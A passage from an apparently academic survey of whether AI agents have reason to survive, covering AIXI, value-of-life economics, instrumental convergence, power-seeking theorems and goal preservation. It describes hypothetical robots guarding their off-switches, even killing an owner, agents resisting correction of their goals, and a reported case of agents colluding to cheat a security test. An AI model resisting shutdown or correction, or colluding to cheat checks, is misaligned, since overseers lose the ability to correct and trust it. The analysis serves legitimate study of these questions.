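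2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. But if the risky action paid 4, it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would stake its life on a coin toss at every step.

What an agent does about death also depends on how likely it thinks death is. Each time AIXI survives a step, it becomes more confident that it was never in danger. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that each step carries a 50 per cent chance of death and that its environment is perfectly safe. After surviving five steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only 1 in 33. Only its own death would be evidence of danger, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that the risk AIXI expects on the path it actually takes shrinks towards zero, even if the true risk doesn't. It may still believe that actions it hasn't taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

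### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing probability could represent total ignorance about what will happen next, rather than the agent's death. They know of no strong argument that it matches the agent's chance of dying. One way for an agent to make decisions under such ignorance is to assume that the missing probability belongs to the worst possible future.

Suppose an agent can either live for ten steps with a reward of 0.5 each or choose an action after which it has no predictions at all, and it values that unknown as the worst possible future. If rewards range from 0 to 1, living is worth 5 and the worst possible future is worth 0, the same as death, so the agent prefers to live. If we subtract 1 from every possible reward, living is worth −5 and the worst possible future is worth −10. The agent still prefers to live, because the subtraction also lowers the value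 of the unknown.

This pessimism can also make an agent reckless. In the environment with the safe and risky actions, rewards are never lower than 1. An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance assumes that, at worst, it will keep receiving 1 at every step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe action, so the agent chooses the risky one. If the interaction does end in death, the agent will probably die within a couple of steps.

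Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that an agent has to be pessimistic about what it doesn't know. It could instead ignore the hypotheses that make no prediction and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. In the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.3 would become 2/3 and 1/3. If the missing 0.1 was a risk of death, the agent would leave that risk out of its decision. Anyone who interprets the missing probability as death has to assign a utility to histories that end early. They could assign zero to all the steps that never happen, but the axioms don't require it.

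### The constant in the value of life

Economists run into the same question when they calculate how much it makes sense to pay for a longer life. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, asked whether Americans had good reason to raise the share of their resources that they spent on health from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. In their simplest model, the utility of a life is the expected number of years multiplied by the utility of each year, and being dead has a utility of zero. The utility of a year depends on how much a person consumes, written as c:

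u(c) = b + c^(1−g) / (1−g)

The number g determines how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Hall and Jones think that it is probably greater than 1, which makes the second term negative. If g is 2, the second term is −1/c. For someone who consumes 2 units a year, everything then depends on the constant b:

| Constant | One year | Forty years |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | −0.5 | −20 |
| b = 1 | 0.5 | 20 |

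With a constant of 0, each extra year makes this person worse off, so she would be better off dead, while with a constant of 1 each extra year is an improvement. If the length of her life is fixed, the constant has no effect on how she spends her money, because raising her consumption from 2 to 4 adds 0.25 to the utility of a year whichever constant is used. Hall and Jones credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with pointing out in 1988 that the constant matters a great deal in this model, although it makes no difference in many other economic models.

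Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, writes that we are "free to normalize" the utility of death to any value, and he chooses zero. He is right, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets us choose one zero point. He then adds a positive constant, b, to the utility of being alive, because without it the people in his model would prefer death to life. Once death is set at zero, the value we choose for b is a substantive assumption about what people prefer. Even with b equal to 1, a person who consumed only half a unit would have a utility of −1 a year. Jones acknowledges that people below a certain level of consumption would still prefer death, but he thinks that level is low enough to ignore for plausible numbers.

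The size of the constant b matters as well as its sign, because it affects how much someone would give up for an extra year of life. With g at 2, Hall and Jones's formula makes a year of life worth b × c² − c units of consumption. For someone who consumes 2 units a year, that is 2 units (one year's consumption) if b is 1, and 6 units (three years' consumption) if b is 2.

Jones uses the same function to ask whether a society should continue with research that will probably make people richer but might kill them. To illustrate, let research raise consumption by 10 per cent with probability 0.99 and kill everyone with probability 0.01. With b at 1 and g at 2, the choice looks like this:

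| Consumption now | Stop research | Continue research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.945 |

The poorer society should continue and the richer one should stop, because richer people gain little from further consumption and have more utility to lose by dying. If b were 0, people consuming 2 units would accept the risk even if research had no chance of making them richer, because they would see the 1 per cent chance of death as a benefit.

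### Ranking death without valuing survival

Any utility function that covers choices between living and dying has to rank death against other outcomes. Ben's indifference is still a ranking, with death equal to survival. If the design leaves death out, AIXI still acts as if death were worth zero.

But an agent can rank death below other outcomes without having a terminal value for survival. To find out whether it has one, we could hold everything else it cares about fixed and change only whether it lives. Ann would still prefer to live, because her extra 10 units come only from existing. AIXI would be indifferent between living for a thousand more steps and dying at once if it knew that every future reward would be 0. It avoids death in other cases only because it has to be alive to collect rewards, much as the brother has to be alive to give his sister penicillin.

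The test is harder to apply to the people in Hall and Jones's model. With b at 1 and g at 2, the utility of a year is 1 − 1/c. We could say that they value each year of existence at 1 for its own sake, and that low consumption subtracts from this. Or we could say that existing has no value for them in itself, and that a year is worth having only if they consume more than 1 unit. Both descriptions give the same function, so they predict the same choices. In their notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson say that a utility function derived from someone's preferences need not match what she actually desires, though they think a match is usually the best explanation of those preferences. But that doesn't help us choose between two sets of desires that produce the same function. A person could therefore pay large sums for extra years of life without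 wanting to exist for its own sake.

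## Survival as a means to other goals

The brother with the penicillin has good reason to stay alive even if he doesn't value his own existence. Several writers on artificial intelligence think the same is true of nearly any capable agent, whatever it wants.

### Robots that play chess and fetch coffee

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a robot that only wants to play chess. The argument goes roughly like this:

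1. The robot does whatever it expects to lead to the most good chess.
2. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess.
3. It can stop people from turning it off without giving up much chess.
4. So it will stop them.

Nobody has to give a robot a wish to survive for it to try to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this and explains it to his friends.

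Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee and points out that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". His example is more modest than Omohundro's because the coffee robot has only one errand, whereas the chess robot can always play another game.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the claim more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defined *instrumental convergence* as the thesis that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Survival is one of his examples. An agent with a goal that extends some way into the future could, in many scenarios, help to achieve it by still being around. So even an agent that doesn't care about survival for its own sake would, in a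 fairly wide range of conditions, care about it to some degree as a means.

Omohundro calls self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom thinks the word misleadingly suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to fill out their tax returns, but they do it because failing to would get them into trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals.

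### When survival is worth securing

Whether an agent should protect itself for the sake of a goal depends on how much difference its survival makes. Let p(on) be the chance of achieving the goal if the agent stays on, and p(off) the chance if it doesn't. Survival is worth securing when

(p(on) − p(off)) × worth of the goal > cost of securing survival

Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and that the effort of guarding its switch subtracts 0.1. If the chance of success is 0.95 with the robot on and 0.05 with it off, guarding the switch adds 0.9 and is well worth the effort. But if another robot would take over and succeed with probability 0.94, guarding the switch adds only 0.01, and the first robot should leave it alone. If the goal were worth 20, the same difference in probability would add 0.2, and the robot should guard its switch after all. So an agent with a very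 important goal may have reason to protect itself even if its replacement is nearly as good.

These numbers apply only if the robot will certainly be switched off unless it guards the switch, and guarding always works. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that anyone will touch the switch, guarding it adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which is less than the robot loses by guarding it, so the robot should go and get the coffee.

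Something can be useful to have but not worth what an agent would have to give up to get it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have more than one goal. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

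Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, counts nothing against an action except lost chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines that the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it. Nothing in its utility function counts against murder, so it may decide to kill him. A robot that also cared about its owner would have to weigh his death against its own survival, and could conclude that surviving wasn't worth killing him.

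Having several goals can also strengthen an agent's reason to survive. Suppose staying alive raises the chance of achieving each of five goals by 0.03, and each goal is worth 1. Survival then adds 0.15 in expected value, which justifies giving up 0.1 to stay alive, though no single goal would justify it. A person with many projects may therefore look after herself in so many circumstances that she seems to value survival for its own sake, when she might only value what it lets her do.

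The inequality is based on the assumption that survival promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous forms of convergence that people worry about. The calculation can still hold for a particular robot with a known goal and known chances, but his argument makes it harder to generalize from such calculations to agents in general.

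### Goals that survival does not serve

There are at least four kinds of case in which an agent gains little or nothing for its goal by surviving:

| Case | Chance if on | Chance if off | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee has already arrived | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The goal is a quiet house, and the robot is noisy | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Another robot will fetch the coffee | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| The robot cares only about the present moment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

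A robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee has no further reason to preserve itself after delivering it. But it might be only 99.9 per cent sure that the cup arrived. Staying on to check could then raise the probability of delivery by up to 0.001, which would justify protecting itself only if doing so had almost no drawbacks. If its goal is instead to keep the house supplied with coffee, the task never ends, so it continues to have a reason to preserve itself.

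If an agent gets in the way of its own goal, it has a reason to stop existing. Gallow gives the extreme example of an agent whose only goal is to kill itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

Omohundro accepts that a system that has copied itself would lose less if one copy were destroyed, but he thinks each copy would still usually want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. The same reasoning applies when another robot could do the work. Suppose the second robot is just as good at fetching coffee as the first, but there is only an 80 per cent chance that it will try. Its chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The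 first robot's survival raises the chance of getting the coffee by 0.19, so it should guard its switch after all.

Real AI systems don't always put themselves first, though. In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that a large group of OpenAI's agents had worked together to cheat on a security test. Some gave up their own computing environments to pass information to the others. This fits the idea that survival matters only as far as it serves a goal, although an agent that loses its computing environment may not have died.

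Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the present, because nothing it does later can advance its goals. Short-term goals can similarly weaken the reason for self-preservation, because protecting itself takes time the agent could spend pursuing them. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spends making itself safer delays the delivery.

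Uncertainty about the goal can also give an agent a reason to let someone turn it off. Russell and his collaborators studied machines that are meant to do what a person wants but are unsure what that is. Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants coffee, and that fetching it is worth 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't. If the robot disables its switch and fetches the coffee, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it leaves the switch alone and she turns it off only when she doesn't want coffee, the expected value is 0.6, so the robot does better by letting her decide. This depends on her knowing what she wants and on the robot believing that she knows.

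### Counting reward functions

Bostrom claimed only that survival helps with a wide range of goals, so a few exceptions don't refute him. But it is hard to say how wide that range is without a way to count goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues proposed one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

Turner and colleagues use a standard mathematical model called a *Markov decision process*. The world has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can take certain actions, which lead to other states with fixed probabilities. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy earns more reward. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

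Suppose a robot that cares about its long-run average reward can either turn itself off for good or enter a room with two corners and stay in one of them forever. The off state and the two corners are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible reward functions. Staying on is optimal for the four in which a corner is worth the most, and turning off is optimal for the other two. If there were 99 corners, each with a different reward, staying on would be optimal for 99 per cent of the reward functions. If there were only one corner, staying on would be optimal for half of them, so the robot would have no tendency either way.

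The general result applies to any reward function and covers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If there are at least two states the agent could stay in forever, then for any one of them, at least as many of the shuffled functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere as make it optimal to end up there. The agent may still pass through that state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room. But an agent can never leave the off state once it has entered, so if it tends to end up elsewhere, it must also tend to avoid being turned off.

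Turner and colleagues describe this as a tendency to seek power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the state now, V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from there, including R(s), and E is the average over possible reward functions. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent cares about the next step compared with the present one. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward is there. A corner from which the robot can also move to the other corner has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, so in this sense survival gives an agent more power than death does.

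The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues kept the rules of movement but ignored the usual score. When going left would let a ghost catch the player, most reward functions favour going another way, because that leads to thousands of other end states. But a "game over" screen that shows the player's final position is a different end state for each position, so dying later elsewhere in the maze counts as one of the alternatives. The result therefore shows only that most reward functions favour avoiding the immediate death, not that they favour staying alive.

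The theorem applies only to an agent that behaves optimally in a finite world whose current state it can always see. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are not fully observable and that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. The general result about avoiding shutdown is also limited to average reward over an endless future. Fetching a single cup of coffee makes no difference to that average, so the result has little bearing on a robot whose only task is to fetch one.

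The theorem also counts every shuffled reward function equally. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some are more likely than others. Thorstad thinks this is a serious problem. An agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will turn itself off, and the fact that it would stay on with shuffled values doesn't affect its choice. The shuffled values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them, but Thorstad thinks it is hard to tell whether it could.

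He also shows that the count depends on how we describe being off. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. In the room with two corners, suppose the robot can choose which of four colours its switch light will show after it turns itself off. There are now four off states and two corners. If all six have different rewards, the tendency to survive is reversed, because being off is optimal for two-thirds of the shuffled functions.

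One could answer that no sensible agent would care about the colour of the light. Thorstad has some sympathy for that answer, but if it's right, we can't predict what an agent will do just by counting states. We also need to know which differences between states the agent is likely to care about.

### Desires chosen at random

Gallow instead imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the whole world might turn out. He treats these numbers as random, assuming that we expect each possible world to satisfy her equally well, that she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and that we can learn nothing about how much she likes one world from how much she likes another.

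Suppose Sia has to choose once between two options, such as leaving a burning building and staying in it. Gallow proves that her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. If we know only that she is perfectly rational, we should think she is as likely to stay as to leave.

He does find three biases, none of them toward self-preservation, when there are more options or later choices to make. Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. And, other things being equal, she is more likely to choose options that let her make more choices later.

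The bias against chance comes from averaging. An option that is certain to lead to one world might be very good or very bad for Sia. If an option could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of four random numbers, so it is less likely to be extreme. If the numbers follow the same normal distribution, the spread of their average is half that of a single number. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. This bias doesn't always favour survival. Gallow notes that if Sia is a very novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

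The bias towards later choices is closer to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either die, which leads to one outcome, or live, which leads to one of four others. If she will be able to choose among the four, she prefers to live unless death is the best of all five outcomes, so the chance that she prefers to live is four in five. If she can't choose and the four are equally likely, she is as likely to prefer death as life. So the bias depends on her being able to choose after she survives. Turner and colleagues get their result in much the same way, since their robot can choose its corner.

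Gallow uses Russian roulette to show how this bias can work against survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. A plan to play three rounds and then stop gives her only a 58 per cent chance of surviving. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette. So if Sia makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, Gallow thinks that, other things being equal, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. If she expects to reconsider after each round, she is still more likely to play, though less so.

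The example shows that a bias towards later choices differs from a bias towards survival, but the situation it describes is unusual. An agent in a burning building will have more choices if it gets out, and most dangers are like that. Gallow doesn't say how often a superintelligence would face each kind of decision, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions. So his results are compatible with survival being a useful means in most situations agents actually face.

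Treating an agent's desires as random is also doubtful. Someone who wants coffee at nine o'clock will probably also be pleased if it comes at one minute past, but on Gallow's assumptions we can infer nothing about her attitude to one outcome from her attitude to the other. Omohundro and Bostrom mostly have in mind agents with a goal that stays the same across many situations, such as winning at chess, and survival is obviously useful to such an agent. Gallow could reply that by assuming goals like these we project human desires onto an alien mind. He grants that a system trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else, but he sets this aside to see what follows from rationality alone.

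Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the exact force of these arguments is still under investigation. They are sympathetic to the point that an AI could want power to some extent without wanting it strongly enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals. Similarly, even if most agents have some reason to stay alive, we can't infer how much they would give up to do so.

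### An ought that lapses with the goal

If the coffee robot ought to guard its switch, that is only because surviving helps it achieve a goal. It no longer ought to once the coffee has arrived, or if its owner changes her mind and the robot stops trying to fetch the coffee. On Broome's wide-scope view, the robot could even comply with the means-end principle by giving up the goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

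Philosophers also disagree about whether just any goal can make it true that an agent ought to preserve itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* contrasts desire-based theories, on which what one ought to do depends on what one desires, with value-based theories, on which it depends on what is worth pursuing. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. On a desire-based theory, this AI ought to stay on if that helps it count, but on a value-based theory, its goal gives it no reason to stay on unless the counting is worth doing. Even then, it may be incoherent if it intends both to finish the count and to let someone turn it off halfway through.

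On either theory, the agent's own worth is not part of the argument, so even a robot that considered itself valuable could have reason to give itself up. If all that mattered to a robot was that the coffee be fetched, and another robot could use its parts to raise the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.97, the first robot ought to let the other take it apart.

If the brother were caught in the fire and heard that a nurse had already given his sister the penicillin, he would no longer have to get out for her sake, even though the fire would be just as dangerous.

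## Preserving the agent, its goals or a successor

Suppose the coffee robot's owner copies its program and memory to a new machine and scraps the old one. The coffee still arrives, but whether the robot has survived depends on whether it is the machine, the particular program now running, a continuing chain of memories and character, or anything that carries on with the same goals.

| What the owner does | Same machine | Same memories and character | Same goal |
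|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the program to a new machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the robot a new goal | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Buys a different coffee robot | No | No | Yes |

In human life, these things usually last or end together, so few people ever have to choose between them. Philosophers have had to invent cases in which some last and others end.

### Parfit's division

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a man with two identical brothers. An accident fatally injures the man's body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons put half of the man's brain into each brother's body, and each half can support a full mental life. The two people who wake up both remember the man's life, have his character and believe that they are him. Parfit's argument goes roughly like this:

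1. If only one of the transplants had worked, the man would have survived.
2. Two successful transplants can't be much worse for him than one.
3. But he can't be identical to both people, since they are two different people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other.
4. So he is neither of them, and strictly speaking he has not survived.
5. So strict survival is not what matters to him.

Parfit thinks that what matters is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, and that it doesn't matter much what causes it.

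The philosopher David Lewis resisted this by holding that two people shared one body until the operation, and that both survive. On his view strict survival can still be what matters, but the number of people who exist before the operation depends on what happens during it. Philosophers who think that we are animals can instead reject the first line, because an animal doesn't go wherever half its brain goes.

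Suppose a machine can record Ann, who gives her own existence a weight of 10, and build a duplicate of her outside the burning building. If she wants her memories and character to continue, she no longer needs to walk out once the duplicate exists. If she wants this very person to continue, the duplicate may not help her. Decision theory permits either preference, but Parfit's case makes the second somewhat harder to defend, because she would have to explain why she would welcome one successful transplant and dread two.

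### Copies and selfishness

Wanting to be copied is different from caring about the copy afterwards. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- It cares about what it perceives, as AIXI cares about its rewards.
- It has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent itself.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

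Wei Dai thinks the second design can't be how human selfishness began, because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. The other two designs produce agents that later act against their own earlier wishes. A comment under the post gives a simple example. An agent is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between these options:

| | Pleasure for the copy that chooses | Pleasure for the other copy |
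|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

Before the copying, an egoist that expects to become both copies would prefer B. But if the copy that chooses is also an egoist, it will choose A, because the other copy's pleasure is no longer its own. If both copies got the same choice, each would end up with 1 when each could have had 2. So the original would want to change itself into some other kind of agent before it is copied.

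Another commenter doubts that a selfish agent needs a detailed description of itself. It may only need a pointer to whichever individual contains that pointer, much as the same memory address can hold different data on different computers. This makes human selfishness less puzzling, but the conflict between the copies remains, because copying the agent also copies the pointer, and each copy of the pointer refers to a different individual.

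Wei Dai expects that an AI of the third design would freeze its values by writing a description of itself into its utility function. A person could do something similar. But they might instead decide that letting their concern narrow was a mistake, and try to restore their earlier values. If they restored the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. Wei Dai doesn't claim to know which of these a person should do.

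### Handing over to a successor

An agent that cares only about a goal doesn't need to ask whether a successor is really a new version of itself. Suppose an agent wants to cure a disease and has a 0.7 chance of success. It could hand over to a successor that has the same goal and a 0.9 chance, but there is only one computer, so the agent would have to shut down for good. Handing over adds 0.2 to the chance of a cure, so the agent should do it.

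It does need to ask, like the coffee robot with an unreliable replacement, how likely the successor is to pursue the goal. If that probability is q, and the successor would otherwise make no progress on the disease, the agent should hand over if

0.9 × q > 0.7

which means that q must be greater than about 0.78.

Now suppose the agent also wants to exist, and that the cure is worth 100 to it:

| Worth of its own existence | Carry on | Hand over |
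|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 90 |
| 10 | 80 | 90 |
| 30 | 100 | 90 |

An agent that gave its existence the same weight as Ann does would still hand over to the successor. It would carry on only if its existence were worth more than 20, the expected gain from the switch.

An agent may even have to give up the goal itself. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and is deciding whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is normally the one it already has. But then a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to switch to preserving ecosystems. Suppose the kidnapper will make a million paperclips if it obeys and destroy every existing one if it refuses. Giving up its goal would then lead to more paperclips than keeping it.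 So keeping a goal, like staying alive, is usually but not always a useful means of achieving that goal.

### Three ways to judge a change of goals

Omohundro argued that capable agents will protect their goals, since a future self with different goals won't pursue the present ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when this is true. In its model, the agent acts on the world at each step and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. Every utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

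Their example is a machine that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, one that gives 1 to everything that could happen. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three possibilities:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
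- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how the changes will affect what it does.

For example, suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant utility of x per step is then worth x / (1 − 0.9), or 10x, in total. Suppose also that the machine averages a utility of 0.6 per step by playing properly, and would average 0.1 by its original standard if it stopped caring about chess.

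| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function, because doing so gives it a total of 10, the highest it could get. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might replace the function or damage its own circuits. The realistic agent leaves the function alone, because it sees that changing it would make its future self play badly.

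Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as its actions are still as good by the original utility function. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, whereas Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy would leave the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

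An agent can have reason to keep its goals without valuing their preservation as an end in itself. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's utility function doesn't depend on whether it modifies itself, so an agent that wants to win at chess protects that goal only because changing it would make winning less likely.

The model doesn't specify whether the agent that acts after a change is the same agent as before. We could also describe each new policy as a successor to the last, so the theorem is about preserving goals and does not show that the agent will preserve itself. Surprisingly, the hedonistic agent may be the one that tries to stay alive. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it will care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function. In other cases, it won't mind being shut down. They leave open which will happen, but it plausibly depends on whether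 the new function also gives 1 to every step the agent spends switched off. If those steps count for 0, the agent has a strong reason to stay on.

The result assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change would do to it. It also doesn't rule out the chess machine tampering with the program that reports who won, since that would leave its utility function unchanged. And goal preservation isn't always welcome. If the designers gave the machine the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted its utility function to change as it learned more about what people value, it may modify itself to stop learning.

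### The timing problem

A realistic agent judges the future by the utility function it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to hold on to its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom and Omohundro rely only on means-rationality, because they want their conclusions to cover agents with any goals at all. The argument is roughly this:

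1. Means-rationality forbids an agent to neglect a required means to a goal it has.
2. Once an agent has abandoned a goal, it no longer has that goal.
3. So if the goal then fails, the agent hasn't neglected the means to any goal it has.
4. Until the agent abandons the goal, giving it up has not yet made it fail.
5. So there is no time at which abandoning a goal is means-irrational.

Southan gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. A critic in the LessWrong discussion counts this as a failure that she could have foreseen on Monday and avoided by keeping the goal. Southan replies that although Ronya fails to do what the goal required, she never fails at a goal she still has, because she had already given this one up when she refused the cake.

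Another critic imagines Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting a necessary means to it. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure one will lack the means to one's goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself.

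The exception is hard to justify in Marian's case. If she intends on the first day that the wall will be blue, and believes that it won't be unless she presses the button, her attitudes don't fit together at that time, whatever happens on the second day. The same is true under Broome's wide-scope principle, but there she can also fix the conflict by giving up the goal at once, which breaks no rule about means. So the argument succeeds for an agent that simply drops a goal, but not for one that keeps a goal while arranging to lose it. If a neighbour would finish the wall anyway, Marian could let her interest lapse without incoherence, just as an agent can hand over to a successor.

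Southan agrees that keeping a goal is usually rational and usually makes the goal more likely to be achieved. He denies only that means-rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. His view is compatible with Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires is more likely to keep them than to change them. Southan also allows that an agent with well-being can have a separate reason to keep a goal, if giving it up would make the agent's life worse.

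### Two ways to add up the future

Some critics think the dispute turns on what it is to have a goal. One of them compares a goal without any desire behind it to an employee telling his boss that he has the goal of finishing a report, when he has no wish to finish it. Another commenter in the same discussion puts the difference in terms of two sums that an agent might maximise:

- Σ V_t0(s_t)
- Σ V_t(s_t)

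Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, V_t0 is the value function the agent has now, at time t0, and V_t is the one it will have at time t. The first sum applies the agent's present goal to the whole future, while the second applies the goal the agent has at each moment to that moment. If the future is uncertain, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to change its goal just before the first of five periods. If it keeps the old goal, each period will be worth 10 by that goal. If it switches, each period will be worth 0 by the old goal and 100 by the new one.

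| | Σ V_t0(s_t) | Σ V_t(s_t) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old goal | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Switch | 5 × 0 = 0 | 5 × 100 = 500 |

An agent that maximises the first sum keeps its goal, and one that maximises the second changes it. Apart from discounting, the first is what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent, and the second is what they call a hedonistic agent.

The second sum, unlike the first, needs a common scale for different goals. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so we could divide all the new goal's numbers by 1,000. Switching would then be worth only 0.5 in total, and the agent would keep its old goal. Everitt and colleagues have a common scale, because all their utility functions run from 0 to 1, but on that scale no goal can score higher than one that gives 1 to everything. The commenter finds it strange that the agent would rush to adopt the easiest goal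 available.

Southan says his argument assumes neither sum. An agent could judge the future by its present goal but ignore that goal's failures in any future where it no longer has the goal. Suppose full success is 10 a period. If the agent would fully succeed by keeping the goal, neither keeping it nor switching involves a shortfall that counts, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. But if keeping the goal would yield only 9 a period, the shortfall that counts over five periods is 5 if the agent keeps the goal and 0 if it switches. An agent that wanted to minimise its failures would therefore give up almost any goal it might not fully achieve. Southan could reply that he only denies that agents break a rule by switching, and doesn't recommend that they minimise anything. That is consistent, but it leaves open how such an agent would choose.

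### Whether the choice of sum is a postulate

An agent can't settle which sum to maximise by consulting the sum it already uses, because either sum gives it a reason not to change. If an agent that maximises the first sum changed to the second, it would switch goals and get 0 instead of 50 by its present standard. An agent that maximises the second sum would keep its old goal if it changed to the first, and would get 50 instead of 500.

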